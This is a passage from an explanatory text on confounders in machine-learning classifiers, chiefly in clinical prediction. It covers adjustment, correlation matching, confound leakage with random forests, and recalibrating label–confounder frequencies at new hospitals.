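Age is often a real risk factor, so a classifier that ignores it may discard valid information. When Brown and colleagues weakened the encoding of age in their networks that detect effusion, error rates became slightly more even across ages, but overall performance fell. When they weakened the encoding of race in networks that detect an enlarged heart, however, some of the resulting networks were fairer than the original and performed just as well, which suggests that they did not need the information about race.

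The same confounder can be partly stable. Parkinson disease does become more common with age, but the 27-year difference in mean age between cases and controls in the Bridge2AI recordings mostly reflects recruitment. Removing age would discard a risk factor, while keeping the association as recorded would exaggerate it. Bayes' rule can separate the two:

odds of disease given voice and age = odds of disease at that age × likelihood ratio of the voice at that age

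The first factor can come from population statistics for the place where doctors will use the classifier. The second has to come from recordings of cases and controls of similar age, and that dataset has few such recordings outside the ages of 60 to 80.

### A confounder that the input barely reveals

Adjustment can fail to help even when P(Y|Z) does change. In one of Landeiro and Culotta's experiments on Yelp reviews, adjusting for whether a business served food improved F1 by up to 20%, but adjusting for the reviewer's gender made predictions slightly worse, including when the association between gender and label shifted a lot.

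The omitted-variable formula explains why there was little to gain. The bias in a word's coefficient is β₂δ₁, where δ₁ is the link between the confounder and the word. Men and women wrote very similar reviews, and a classifier trained to recognise the reviewer's gender reached an F1 of only 0.64. With δ₁ close to zero, a change in β₂ hardly matters. Landeiro and Culotta attribute the small loss to overfitting, because the appended gender features were associated with the label in training but did not help prediction.

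One suggestion is to adjust only for variables that experts expect to affect the input, or to set the adjustment strength v separately for each variable according to its influence. A simple precaution is to first train a classifier to predict the confounder from the input. If it does little better than chance, a shift in that confounder can do little damage.

### Errors in the recorded confounder

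Researchers often infer a confounder such as gender from names or text, and some of the inferred values are wrong. These errors make the confounder look less related to the label than it is, which statisticians call attenuation bias. If the two values are equally common and a random share p of them is wrong, the observed correlation is

r′ = (1 − 2p) · r

When 20% of the confounder labels are wrong, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.48. The classifier then gives the confounder features smaller coefficients and leaves more of the confounder's effect in the words. The errors also make it harder to tell which words indicate the confounder. In a test on the New York and Los Angeles tweets, 20% errors more than doubled the standard deviation of F1 across shifts, from 0.028 to 0.062.

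Landeiro and Culotta proposed a correction called correlation matching in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*. It starts with a classifier that predicts the confounder, trained on separate data. Cross-validation on those data gives the variance of its errors, Vₑ. Subtracting Vₑ from the variance of the predicted confounder gives an estimate of the true confounder's variance, V_z. The estimated true correlation is then

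r̂ = r′ · √(1 + Vₑ/V_z)

In the example with 20% errors, Vₑ is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and V_z is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The square root of 0.25/0.09 is 1.67, and multiplying it by 0.48 recovers the true correlation of 0.8.

The next step is to revise the predicted confounder values themselves. The method looks for the set of values that maximises

average probability of the chosen values − |r̂ − their correlation with the label|

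It does this approximately, by flipping one value at a time as long as each flip brings the correlation closer to r̂. It then performs ordinary backdoor adjustment using the revised values.

In the two-city task, the gender classifier had an F1 of 0.784. Correlation matching raised the F1 for predicting the city by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, about as much as using the true genders did. Landeiro and Culotta also tried discarding users whose gender was uncertain, but this added only a few points, and requiring 90% confidence removed about half of the training data.

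Correlation matching depends on a reasonably good confounder classifier. When the classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, the method did worse than leaving the errors uncorrected. It also assumes that the error rate measured on the separate data applies to the main data. In a harder task, predicting who smokes, both correlation matching and adjustment with the true genders scored about 5 points below ordinary training when there was no confounding shift.

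### A confounder that nobody recorded

Backdoor adjustment and balancing both require a record of the confounder. When there is none, one option is to look for relationships that hold in every environment, such as every hospital or US state. *When Shift Happens* argues that this is not enough when the distribution of a hidden confounder differs between environments.

In the paper's main example, the label rises with the input within each environment, but environments with higher inputs have lower labels on average. A model trained on the pooled data learns that the label falls as the input rises. Methods designed to perform well in new environments, including IRM and GroupDRO, made similar mistakes. A linear model correctly learned that the label rises with the input once it was given summary statistics for each environment, such as the mean and spread of its inputs. These statistics act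 as a proxy, a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden confounder. Adding a variable that the hidden confounder directly affects helped further.

The paper therefore recommends learning relationships specific to each environment and collecting more proxies, even if they do not cause the label. On real tabular data, such as hospital readmissions and food stamp records, XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, averaged 77.0% accuracy in new environments, compared with 72.3% for GroupDRO and 64.9% for IRM. XGBoost's accuracy was 69.9% with only the inputs that most clearly cause the label. Adding inputs that arguably cause it raised accuracy to 76.7%, and the remaining inputs added only 0.3 percentage points. The comparison of methods averages over random settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning.

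These experiments support the paper's claim better than its theorem does. The theorem's proof combines two inequalities. By the chain rule for mutual information, both can hold only if the input is exactly as informative about the label within environments as in the pooled data, which is usually false under hidden confounding.

### Confound leakage

Regressing a confounder out of the features can add information about that confounder to them. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, show how this happens with features that take only a few values. Suppose a symptom is coded 0 or 1, and its average is 0.50 at site A and 0.51 at site B. Regression subtracts each site's average, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 at site A and −0.51 and 0.49 at site B. The feature's correlation with the site is now zero, but a decision tree, which splits the data at thresholds, can identify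 the site by separating −0.51 from −0.50 and 0.49 from 0.50.

Leakage can also occur with continuous features that are not normally distributed. If one group's values have two peaks, subtracting each group's average can move the other group's values into the gap between the peaks, where a nonlinear model can distinguish them.

As an extreme case, Hamdan and colleagues treated the label itself as the confounder and tried to remove it. Performance should have fallen, and with logistic regression it did. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, it rose on seven of ten public datasets. In a heart disease task with two binary features, a single decision tree shrank from 117 nodes to 5 while its AUC rose from 0.74 to 0.99.

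Hamdan and colleagues also studied a realistic case, using random forests to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features of 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Removing a confounder that masks a signal can legitimately improve predictions, so they repeated the analysis after shuffling each feature's values among the participants. Shuffled features contain no information about who has ADHD, but regressing out only the depression score still gave an AUC of 0.84. The forest was evidently using information about the depression score in the adjusted features, and that score had a correlation of 0.61 with the diagnosis.

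Fitting the regression to healthy people only did not prevent the leak. The AUC with shuffled features was still 0.79.

A classifier like this is worse than an unadjusted one in that the regression uses each new patient's true depression score, so the forest can directly apply the old association between depression and ADHD, however much it has changed. Backdoor adjustment avoids this because it leaves the features unchanged and averages over the confounder's possible values.

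Better performance after confound removal is a reason to run the shuffling test. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports a small improvement after removing sex, age and education, and attributes it to leakage. Passing the test does not prove that there is no leakage, since Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can definitively rule it out.

### Keeping the confounder and recalibrating

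Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, propose keeping the information about the confounder and updating its association with the label. They assume that inputs with a given label and confounder value look the same everywhere, so only the frequencies of the combinations, P(Y,Z), change. A classifier first learns to predict label and confounder together. At a new hospital, one rescales its probabilities:

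P_new(y,z|x) ∝ P_train(y,z|x) · P_new(y,z) / P_train(y,z)

Summing over z then gives the probability of the label. In the earlier example, two sites swap their label rates of 50% and 20%. A note with no information except a 90% probability of coming from site A had an ordinary score of 0.47 and an adjusted score of 0.35. Its rescaled score is 0.23, which is exactly the probability of the label after the swap.

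One can estimate the new frequencies without labels by starting from the training frequencies, rescaling the predictions for a sample of new patients, averaging them to update the frequencies, and repeating until the frequencies stop changing. On CheXpert X-rays, Sun and colleagues varied the association between label and confounder in the test data. Invariant classifiers performed about the same throughout. The recalibrated ones performed better, and their performance rose as the association became stronger in either direction.

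This method requires well-calibrated probabilities and inputs that carry evidence about the label as well as the confounder. If tweets revealed only gender, the method could not detect from unlabelled tweets that the link between gender and city had reversed. It also fails if a new scanner changes how the disease looks.

### Which facts favour which choice

*Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (Ploddi, Martin and colleagues, 2026) covers 18 papers on building clinical prediction models that work in new populations. Methods aimed at a specific population needed either data from that population or prior knowledge of which relationships are stable. In one of these papers, adjusting for confounders using only the original data did not make models robust to shifts caused by selection bias. The choice therefore depends mainly on what a hospital knows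 about the place where it will use the classifier.

| Facts about the deployment setting | Choice they favour |
|---|---|
| P(Y\|Z) is likely to weaken by more than half or reverse, no local data are available, and the input clearly reveals the confounder | Adjust or balance, if the training data record the confounder accurately and include every combination of it with the label |
| P(Y\|Z) has a stable cause, and staff know the confounder's value for each new patient | Use the confounder openly as an input |
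| P(Y\|Z) has changed, but the disease looks the same within each group, and local data are available | Recalibrate to the local frequencies |
| The appearance of the disease or the definition of the label has also changed | Collect local labels, then test and possibly retrain |

When a model uses a confounder explicitly, staff can see the association it assumes and replace that association when it goes out of date. If nobody updates it, the model applies the old association as if it still held, which happened in Rao and colleagues' tests.

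A modest number of local labels is often enough to check whether label rates still differ between the two sites. With 100 labelled notes from each site, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points. This is precise enough to determine whether the original 30-point difference has disappeared, but not whether it has narrowed to 20 points.
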